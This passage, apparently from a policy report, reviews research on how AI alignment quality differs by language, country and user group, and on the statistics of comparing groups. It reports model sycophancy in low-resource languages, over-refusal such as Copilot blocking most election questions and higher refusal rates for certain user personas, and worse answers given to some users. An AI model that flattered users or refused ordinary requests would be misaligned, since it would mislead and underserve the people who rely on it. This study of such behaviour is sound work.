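In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions to four newer models in 13 combinations of language and country. They found that changing only the language of the prompt brought the answers little closer to the local population's or moved them further away. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers, compared with a plain question in English.

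| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Model plays a local person | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The first two prompts are closest to ordinary use and help least. The disagreement over language may come from the form of the answer. Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question in each setting, which cannot match a divided population. If a population splits 40/30/20/10 across four options, even the best single answer has a Wasserstein distance of 0.27 from the population's answers.

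A reporting rule would have to specify the language, the framing and the answer format. DeepSeek-R1's average score was only 0.04 below its score for its best-matched country, so these choices could easily determine whether a country appears well or badly served.

### Do the scores survive a change of format?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 WVS and Pew questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

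Leaving out a neutral option can even make a model appear to have an opinion. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues offered "no preference" as an answer, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave ten survey questions to twelve models under 30 system prompts that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on a standard two-axis map of the world's cultural values. All ten, including those from China, fell in the half associated with Western self-expression. But a change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 map units, comparable to the distance between some countries. When asked about homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave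 a different answer from its original one under 25 of 29 alternative prompts.

For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise from sampling and rephrasing with the spread between models. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. That figure probably overstates the problem for per-group reporting, because they added the two sources of noise together, although independent errors partly cancel. Also, a regulator who asks if one model fits Egypt worse than Canada needs to compare the noise with differences between countries rather than differences between models.

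Refusals are harder to deal with. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model tuned for Arabic, refused the one on national pride. Cultures differ most on those questions, so a score that skips them compares countries only on topics where they differ less.

Later tests give stronger evidence for the reliability of rankings than of the scores themselves. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, each model's country scores correlated with the originals at between 0.97 and 0.997. The same countries scored high and low, although a correlation would not detect an equal fall in every score. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models 224 dilemmas, each with two defensible options that reflected opposing values. The models' rankings agreed better than chance across roles, topics, two languages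 and sampling settings. However, 57% of answers were on the secular or emancipative side when models acted for a user, compared with 80% when they judged someone else's behaviour, and one model moved from 19th place to 4th between roles.

Even a stable ranking can be an artefact of the order in which the options are listed. *GYROval* kept that order fixed, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 items where the researchers could identify its position. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore appear to have consistent values.

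Survey scores can support a claim that a model fits one country worse than another if several question wordings and formats give the same result, but they cannot support a pass mark such as 0.85. An official wording would make the test repeatable, but the score could still be a product of that wording.

### Better scores, flatter cultures

A developer with poor scores could try to raise them by training its model on survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters this way in *Aligned but Flattened*. They prompted each model to play people from 14 countries and compared its answers with those of real respondents. Fit improved in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

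They also measured how much the answers differed between people from different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9 and the untuned models scored 17.5 to 31.2, but no tuned model scored above 10.6. When asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat". Nearly all the tuned models gave the answer "do not trust very much" for every person they simulated.

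Scoring a model by exact matches with individuals rewards it for always giving the most popular answer. Suppose people who fit the same description split 40/30/20/10 on a question. A model that always gives the most popular answer matches 40% of them, while a model that gives all four answers in the right proportions matches only $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 30\%$. Total variation distance, where lower is better, ranks the more faithful model first, with a distance of 0 against 0.6 for the other. A regulator that uses survey data should therefore compare whole distributions.

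Zhang and colleagues also suspect a deeper cause, that fine-tuning compresses cultural information into a small part of the network, but they do not claim to have proved it. The experiment used small models and only 20 training respondents per country, so large commercial models may behave differently. Part of the human figure of 37.9 also comes from disagreement between individuals that is unrelated to nationality.

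Tuning can also change which groups a model fits worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele tuned a Polish model on the five demographic groups it fitted worst. All five improved, and the measured misfit fell by 16.8%. The worst-fitted groups were elderly Americans before tuning and elderly Chinese people afterwards. The procedure took fewer than 1,200 training examples and under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. A firm could easily raise the score of any group named in a rule, so the regulator would also need results for groups the firm did not choose.

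### Should a model mirror a population's opinions?

A perfect score may be undesirable. The World Values Survey asks whether homosexuality is justifiable. If 80% of a country's people answer "never", a model would fit that country best by answering "never" 80% of the time, including to gay users. A model that never condemned gay users would score worse, and a per-group report would present this as a defect.

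Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a close match is good. Liu and colleagues suggest the average human distribution as a plausible goal, because no model can match every country at once. But that average could still be a bad target, since a majority of humanity can be hostile to a minority too. Opinions also change. The models Liu and colleagues tracked matched the most recent of three survey waves most closely, so a rule that kept using an old survey as the target would penalise a model for following public opinion.

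National figures can completely hide how poorly a model represents minorities. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the national figure of 50% exactly, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6.

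Research on pluralistic alignment, which treats disagreement as something a model should represent, offers alternatives to mirroring. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims:

- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population does. This suits a company simulating an opinion poll. It makes little sense for advice, because chance would decide which moral view a user received.
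- Steerable pluralism means following a particular perspective on request. A novelist could ask for a hostile character's views without the model offering them to everybody.
- Overton pluralism means setting out the range of views that people hold on a question. The model could describe the majority's view without adopting it, though somebody must still decide which views are defensible enough to include.

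Predicting opinions is also different from endorsing them. Regulators could ask how accurately a model predicts each country's survey answers, which is close to what Liu and colleagues measured. A model that misrepresents Egyptian opinion would mislead a journalist or an aid worker, whatever values its developer wanted it to express.

Another option is to test whether a model gives each user the kind of answer that user wants. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, built from PRISM, with 23,763 questions based on 1,396 people from 74 countries and regions. GPT-4o converted these people's stated preferences, on qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety, into questions with one suitable and one unsuitable answer. Three AI judges then compared each model's answer with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied the stated preferences in 79.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3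 in 62.6%.

This largely avoids the problem of a hostile majority, because the preferences concern the qualities of an answer rather than moral opinions. But all three judges were also among the five models tested. The sample also averages only 19 people per country or region, so the country results have the same weakness as other PRISM results.

For a public chatbot asked about a contested moral question, setting out the range of views seems the most defensible of the three aims, but researchers have tested it the least by group. In literature available up to October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found four papers that met their criteria for testing it against a whole population, and none that did so by country or subgroup.

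## Safety and answer quality by language and by user

Alignment quality here means how safe and useful a model's answers are. Measuring this does not require a regulator to decide whose opinions the model should reflect, as scoring cultural fit does.

### What safety training costs each language

*Who Pays More for Safety?* measures Safety Cost by comparing each released model with a copy that has had most of its safety training removed. It uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, because these are likely to trigger a model's safety training. GPT-4o translated the questions from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful of each pair of answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the copy won, averaged over three sets of questions.

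| Model | Safety Cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

The researchers conclude that Safety Cost is consistently higher for users of languages other than English, but that clearly holds for only two of the four models. The models also differ mostly in English, where their Safety Cost varies by 40 points, compared with 14 points in the other languages.

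A score of 50% means that neither version was more helpful. Gemma's safety-trained version was more helpful on average in every language, but speakers of the other five languages got a smaller improvement. Llama has almost no gap because its two versions were about equally helpful in every language. A regulator who saw only the gaps would rank Gemma as the least fair, even though its safety training seems to have done less damage than Llama's in all six languages. Part of Gemma's advantage may be an artefact, because removing the safety training also made the copy slightly worse at ordinary tasks.

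Among answers of similar length, the gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5 shrank but remained, at 13.3 and 8.0 points. On questions that do not sound dangerous, they fell to 6.2 points and zero, so the problem arises mainly when a question sounds sensitive. Refusals explain only part of the gaps. When both versions answered, the judge's most common reason for preferring one was that it gave more usable or more complete information.

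For Qwen3, the researchers attribute the reversed gap to safety training that doesn't take effect outside English. Their own figures give this explanation limited support. The released model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests 6.7% of the time in English and 7.0% on average in the other five languages, with Korean the worst at 10.2%. They also trained two small Qwen models that differed only in whether 20,000 training examples were English safety data. Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages, so English safety data did the most damage in English. The direction of the gap apparently depends on how the model is trained, so a regulator could not assume it in advance.

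The researchers want developers to publish Safety Cost alongside refusal rates. Only the developer could calculate it for private models such as those behind ChatGPT, because outsiders don't have access to a version without safety training.

### Agreeing with the user in 38 languages

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities. It used 150 prompts per topic in each of 38 languages, and two fluent speakers of each language checked the translations.

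The models did not write answers. Each prompt came with two prepared replies, one endorsing the user's view and one disagreeing or declining. The researchers calculated how likely the model was to produce each reply:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

The reply has $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the $k$th token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. Dividing by $N$ avoids penalising longer replies. The researchers counted the model as sycophantic on a prompt if the endorsing reply had the higher score.

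The languages fall into three groups: 19 with plenty of training text, 14 with less, and five, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from tuning data. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model favoured the endorsing reply.

| Model | Plenty of text | Less text | Almost absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
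| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The cause of this pattern is unclear. A model that did not understand the prompt might pick the endorsing reply about half the time, and four of the six models have rates of 45 to 57% in the last column. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a failure to understand the prompt rather than a stronger tendency to please the user. The increase was about as large on harmless topics as on dangerous ones. Shah and colleagues interpret this as a failure of safety training, but not understanding the prompts would produce the same result. Random choice cannot easily explain the rates above 70% that several models reached on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, though the wording of the prepared replies might.

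A model may serve Khmer speakers badly because it doesn't understand Khmer or because its safety training is inadequate. If it doesn't understand the language, it needs more Khmer text before it needs more safety training. A required report would be more useful if it included a comprehension score alongside the sycophancy rate.

Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, ranks very differently depending on which languages a report covers. It has the lowest rate of the six models in the first two columns and the second highest in the last. A report on only the 33 better-resourced languages would make it look like the safest choice.

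### Copilot's answers about elections

Some safeguards work by refusing to answer. In 2024, Microsoft's search chatbot Copilot had a filter that blocked many questions about elections and sent users to ordinary search results. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, asked Copilot 100 questions about the European and American elections in ten languages, asking each question twice. On the European election, the filter blocked 93% of queries in English and 23% in Greek. On the American election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German. The number of speakers does not explain how the languages ranked, since the filter blocked queries less often in German than in Polish, which has fewer speakers.

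The filter's block rate also depended on the combination of language and subject. On 20 questions that differed little except in naming the EU or the US, the overall rates were only two points apart. In Dutch, however, the filter blocked 45% of the American questions and 25% of the European ones, so Dutch speakers had less protection on the election in which they could vote.

Stanusch and colleagues have some reason to treat a high blocking rate as protection against false information. ChatGPT, which blocked very little, wrongly told them that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. But they wrote their questions to resemble those of ordinary citizens, and a chatbot that blocks 93% of them is not much help to someone who wants to know how to vote. To know which language Copilot served best, a regulator would also need to know how many of the blocked answers would have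 been correct.

Three months later, the researchers repeated 50 of the European questions in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. The filtering rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish, leaving all four languages at roughly 30%. Microsoft had nearly closed the gap by removing most of the filtering from the languages that had it. The researchers discovered the change by chance. An annual report could have shown a large gap or almost none, depending on the month of the test.

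### Joint tests by governments

Public bodies can put the same prompts to several models and have native speakers grade the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test by an international network of AI safety institutes and government offices. Singapore led the work, and Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. They translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

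Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The rates in every other language were within about 10 to 15% of the English rate, and English was not always the safest. On privacy, for example, one model's rate was about 14% lower in English than in its best other language. The choice of model could matter more than the language, since the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 points within a category.

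A third model graded the same answers. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Its most common error was accepting answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. Errors like these can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose people accept 90% of a model's English answers and 80% of its Japanese ones, and the grading model wrongly accepts a further 2% in English and 15% in Japanese. The published figures would be 92% for English and 95% for Japanese.

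Human graders can be unreliable too. Most languages had only a few graders, and the Cantonese graders found that some prompts did not fit their setting. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the graders applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired.

A later exercise by the network tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also covers this exercise. Agents were only marginally safer in English overall, with a pass rate of about 40%, and in some categories they did worse in English than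 in other languages. The two automated judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because they were too lenient.

Automated judges did better in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, where GPT-5-mini agreed with a native speaker on about 77% of verdicts in each of English, Korean and Chinese. When both chose a winner, they chose the same one 88 to 93% of the time. However, each language had only one human grader, and picking the more helpful of two answers may be easier than recognising harm in one. A reporting rule should require a human check for each language and each kind of test, since good agreement in one language or test does not guarantee it in another.

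Joint testing spreads the expense of translators and graders, and each institute can contribute speakers of its own languages. The network now has ten members, including the United States (UK AISI, 2026). Joint testing also gives every model the same prompts, which firms testing separately could not arrange. But the institutes did not disclose which of the two models got which scores, so buyers cannot use the results, and newer models had overtaken both by the time Vij and colleagues published. A duty on firms could cover every release, including private models, but each firm would choose its own translations and judges unless the regulator fixed them. It would make sense for public bodies to maintain the prompts and a set of human-graded answers, and for firms to run the tests. Some prompts would have to stay secret so that firms could not train on them.

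### Users who write in the same language

Reporting by language misses differences between people who speak the same language. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) is an early voluntary study of such differences, published by OpenAI. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers could resend the first message of a real conversation under a different name. They compared answers for names associated with women and men and with four racial groups, using six models and millions of chats. Another language model assessed the answers, so people had to read fewer private chats.

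The study found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. It also looked for pairs of answers that reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. For gender, the rate was below 0.1% overall but exceeded 2% for story-writing with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the problem with that task was not visible in the average. The automated ratings matched people's ratings closely on gender but less well on race.

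Outsiders cannot reproduce these results because the chats are private, but they can apply the method to public prompts. A more serious limitation is that the method changes the name but not the message, while people also differ in how they write and what they ask about, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara placed a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B all did significantly worse when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. But a model wrote most of the biographies,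 which the researchers admit may be caricatures, and few users introduce themselves this way.

Tests of newer models suggest that such labels now have a smaller effect. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) added one line to a chatbot's memory, stating that the user spoke English as a second language, left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. It then measured how often the answers left out information important to a decision. The paper predicted an increase in these omissions of at least 10 percentage points for Gemini and DeepSeek, but the largest increase was 8 points, for Gemini with second-language speakers (95% interval 1 to 15). Leaving school at 15 had no clear effect on any model.

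The researchers conclude that identity alone barely matters. That may understate its effect on Gemini, which left out such information 16% of the time in a related experiment without a long memory. An 8-point increase would raise that rate by half. A stored preference had a far larger effect, raising Gemini's rate to 64%. If people with less schooling more often ask for brief answers, they could lose important information this way even when the model ignores their schooling.

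How people write also affects the answers they get. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. The researchers rated features of each request, such as vocabulary and organisation, on a four-level scale. Each step up improved the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, depending on the feature, so moving from the bottom to the top on the most influential feature would add about 0.4 points. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes, but poorly organised requests tended to receive poorly organised answers.

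Some of this effect may come from missing information rather than weak English, because one of the features was how fully the request developed its ideas. The automated judge's scores also correlated only moderately with people's scores, at 0.55. *Lost in Translation* covers only the first answer, and a user can ask for a better one, though that takes extra time.

Dialect can have a similar effect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that accuracy on one general-knowledge test fell by 7 to 20 points when the researchers rewrote questions in Singaporean or African American English. The figures cover only questions each model had answered correctly in standard English, so random variation in its answers could only lower the score. Several of the models were also small.

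A company could therefore truthfully report that names make no difference even if some groups get worse answers because of how they write. A better test would use messages from members of each group, but collecting them raises the privacy problem that testing by language avoids.

### What companies have promised

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already recommends some of what a reporting duty would require. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) advises developers to report results by language, type of harm and disagreement between graders instead of one overall score, and to check automated judges separately in each language. The guidance covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, where publishing the test questions could be dangerous, so it advises developers to disclose their methods and aggregate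 results but keep sensitive items private.

It suggests limiting the work by fully testing a few priority languages, doing basic testing for more, and setting a minimum safety standard for languages with little data. A reporting duty could use the same tiers, which would partly answer the objection that every added language is expensive. But models often perform worst in the lowest-tier languages, so the minimum standard would need to include enough testing to detect serious failures.

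The voluntary commitments that AI companies endorsed in New Delhi are vaguer. Bhatia and colleagues say they require model providers to conduct multilingual evaluations, but the wording quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* is about working together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages. A company could do this without publishing results for any language.

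## A moderation test in eleven languages, and the statistics of small groups

Platforms use automated moderation to decide which posts to block, and chatbot companies use similar systems, called guard models, to screen users' requests. Alignment quality here means how well such a system separates harmful messages from harmless ones in each language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, from October 2026, tests five systems and proposes rules for reporting the results.

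Two of the three researchers behind the test, Gabriel Lars Sabadin and Nicola Harding, founded Tuteliq, a Swedish company that develops safety tools. The third, Sarah Kingston, advises it. Tuteliq would gain if regulators agreed with the researchers that systems should judge what a message does instead of which words it contains. However, the test includes none of the company's products, and the researchers have released their code and results.

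### Telling hate from its look-alikes

The test messages come from HateCheck and its multilingual version, two public collections of messages that native speakers wrote or checked. Both include contrasting pairs. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, but "queer" can also be an insult, and a system that relies on vocabulary cannot tell the two uses apart. Sometimes the same message can be harmful or harmless depending on who sends it. A request that a 13-year-old keep some chats secret from their mother could come from a stranger grooming the child or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The researchers found no public test set with contrasting pairs for grooming, coercion or scams, so they tested only hate speech.

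The test compared two sets of messages rather than matched pairs. One set had 882 to 973 harmless messages per language that resemble hate, such as posts quoting an insult to condemn it. The other had 138 to 145 hateful messages per language that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The five systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (PolyGuard and a small and a large version of Qwen3Guard).

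The main measure is the chance that a system scores a random hateful message above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. The researchers compared this score with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which averages the share of hateful messages and the share of harmless messages that each speaker labelled correctly. The two measures are equal for a system that only answers yes or no.

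By this standard, 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language fell reliably short of native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the annotators were easy to match because they had labelled 55% of the harmless messages hateful. The standard was hardest to meet in English because the English collection kept only messages that most annotators agreed on, but 46 of the 50 combinations in other languages also fell short.

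This is good evidence that the five systems often confuse hate with messages that merely look like it, but weaker evidence about products in use. Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, so a hate-speech test is outside their intended task. The messages are also artificial. The study includes no language with very little training data, so it probably understates the differences between languages.

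The larger guard models did much better, but only in some languages. Averaged over nine languages, the ranking score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi, written in Latin letters in this collection, it stayed at 0.54. PolyGuard's developers trained it on both Arabic and Hindi, but it scored the same in them as the large Qwen3Guard. The gap between the best and worst languages was 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard, 0.29 for the large one and 0.33 for PolyGuard.

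Three models are too few to establish that progress generally widens the gap. No language's ranking score fell between the two versions of Qwen3Guard, so the wider gap does not by itself mean that anyone was worse off. The error rates are more troubling, because at its ordinary setting the large version missed 63% of the Arabic hate speech, compared with 50% for the small one, so a developer could truthfully report a better average while protecting Arabic speakers less.

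### False alarms and missed hate

A system that never blocks anything raises no false alarms. The table shows why this matters for a reporting rule by giving both the percentage of harmless messages each system flagged and the percentage of hateful ones it missed.

| System | Harmless flagged, Hindi | Harmless flagged, other ten languages | Hate missed, Hindi | Hate missed, other ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
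| Word list | 0.0 | 4.3–52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3–100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 57.7 | 39.1–61.8 | 18.6 | 18.6–54.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 22.7 | 40.0–49.9 | 72.1 | 15.0–49.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 19.9 | 23.0–31.1 | 77.1 | 8.6–63.4 |
| PolyGuard | 56.7 | 58.9–69.0 | 40.0 | 0.7–15.9 |

The word list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari script, so it recognised nothing in the romanised Hindi messages, raising no false alarms and missing all the hate. The three guard models also flagged fewer harmless messages and missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. If regulators required developers to report only false alarms, four of the five systems would appear to treat Hindi speakers best. The toxicity classifier missed far less hate, so romanised Hindi alone doesn't explain the other systems' misses.

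Reporting only missed hate would mislead in the opposite direction. PolyGuard missed 0.7% of hateful English messages but flagged 61% of harmless ones. Both errors can also be common in the same language. PolyGuard flagged harmless messages most often in Arabic, at 69%, and missed 16% of hateful Arabic messages, a higher share than in any other language except Hindi.

A firm can trade one error for the other by changing the score at which its system blocks a message. The researchers therefore want firms to report that threshold along with the ranking score, which does not depend on it. A chatbot developer could report the equivalent errors of refusing harmless requests and answering harmful ones.

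The researchers want regulators to require results by language in platforms' risk assessments and to treat the gap between languages as a measure of whether a service protects all its users. They would make the gap the headline figure and report it alongside the worst-served language's error rate and the gap expected by chance. The comparison with chance can change the conclusion. The large Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rates differed by up to 11.2 points between languages, but chance alone would produce a gap of about 11.6. Its gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, far above the 23.5 expected by chance.

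### Why equal groups look unequal

Suppose a model has a true agreement rate of 60% with each of twenty groups, and a tester collects 100 independent judgements from each. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 0.049$$

or 4.9 points. Some groups will score above 60% and others below it by luck, and the best-to-worst gap compares the luckiest group with the unluckiest. For $n$ groups, the expected gap in standard errors is

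$$d_2 = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left[1 - (1-\Phi(x))^n - \Phi(x)^n\right] dx$$

as given in SAS's *D2 Function*, where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one result falls below $x$. A point $x$ lies between the lowest and highest results unless all $n$ results are above it or all are below it, and the formula subtracts those two chances from 1. For twenty groups, the table in Quality America's *control chart constants* gives 3.735. Multiplying by 4.9 gives an expected gap of about 18 points between groups that the model serves equally well.

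More data shrinks the gap slowly, because the standard error falls only with the square root of the number of judgements. With 1,500 judgements per group, the expected gap is still nearly 5 points. The same calculation for other numbers of groups gives these gaps, in percentage points:

| Groups | 100 judgements each | 400 each | 1,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
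| 10 | 15.1 | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 18.3 | 9.1 | 4.7 |

A regulator therefore cannot compare raw gaps between traits that have different numbers of groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) gives the example of a model whose true accuracy varies as much across 15 age groups as across 40 languages. If the same total amount of data were divided evenly among the groups in each case, every common measure of disparity would on average be higher for language. Small groups add to the problem, as with the religion gaps in the audit of nine reward models.

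The usual way to put an interval around a statistic is the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and recalculates the result, but it fails for the gap between languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that, in simulations with ten languages, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval never included a true gap of zero and included a true gap of 10 points only 64 to 76% of the time. The paper recommends instead shuffling the test results between languages while keeping the number of cases in each language fixed. The average gap across many shuffles is the gap to expect if the system served every language equally.

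Lum and colleagues propose replacing the gap with the variance of the groups' scores, because its error has a simple form:

$$\text{expected variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average squared standard error}$$

In the example of twenty equal groups, the true variance is zero, but the measured scores would vary by about 4.9 points. Subtracting the last term removes this error, and a second correction makes the bootstrap work. They applied this method to a model that predicts income from census data. The model had seemed to differ significantly by race and age in how often it identified high earners, but with the corrections the difference was no longer significant. However, a variance doesn't show which group is served worst, and few readers would know whether 9 squared points is a lot.

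### How many judgements a comparison needs

Suppose a regulator wants to distinguish a group with a 60% agreement rate from one with 65%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist and wants an 80% chance of finding the real one, which statisticians call 80% power. The standard calculation, of the kind in UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests*, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.65 \times 0.35)}{(0.65 - 0.60)^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

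judgements from each group. With only 100 per group, the test would detect the difference about 11% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would mean very little. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, warns of the same mistake in comparisons between models. Of 34 much-compared pairs on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, six were so close that a reliable verdict typically needed about 500 votes.

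The figure of 1,470 also assumes a single comparison. Twenty groups make 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equal, separate tests at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 190 to limit the risk of even one false finding to 5%, which raises the requirement to about 3,800 judgements per group.

Repeated judgements by one rater raise it too. A person who dislikes long answers will probably dislike the next long answer, so twenty judgements from that person carry less information than one each from twenty people. If each rater gives $m$ judgements and any two by the same rater have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

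$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

which follows from a variance formula that Lee uses. With twenty judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and 1,470 becomes about 4,300 judgements from some 210 people. Asking the same people for more cannot make up for too few raters. At that correlation, the 43 people in the smallest region in the reward-model audit could never provide more information than 430 independent judgements.

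In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by resampling real ratings. They counted how many judgements it took to tell a faithful model from one with some of its answers randomly changed. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of twenty. Taking the batches into account raised the number needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. The factor of five is approximate because they tried only a few round numbers.

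The hateful messages in the moderation study came from only about 20 templates per language, and this repetition made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent messages. By the study's calculations, about 200 independent cases per language are enough to detect one language with an error rate 10 points above the usual 10%, and about 800 are enough to detect a 5-point difference. A firm would need that many cases for each type of error and each kind of harm it reported separately.

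Combining traits multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations, which would need 44,100 independent judgements at 1,470 each. Groups in real datasets are far smaller than that. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing models that predict patients' risks, examined 78 groups with a median of 308 patients. The smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

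Leaving combinations out can hide real differences, though. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), ethnicity affected people's safety ratings only together with another factor, such as gender or the severity of the harm. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The evidence is mixed, since statistical models with such combinations predicted ratings about as well as models without them. The paper recommends recruiting more raters and giving each one fewer items when the budget is limited.

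These numbers support reporting by language for questions with checkable answers, because a tester can write another thousand Khmer questions without finding another thousand Khmer raters. For people's preferences, a regulator would have to accept tests that cover only a few groups, detect only large differences, or have high costs.

### Intervals for the lowest group

For a group that the tester named in advance, an ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistics, explains that this guarantee no longer holds for a group chosen because its result was the most extreme. In the example of twenty equal groups, the ordinary interval for the lowest group would exclude the true value of 60% about 40% of the time instead of 5%.

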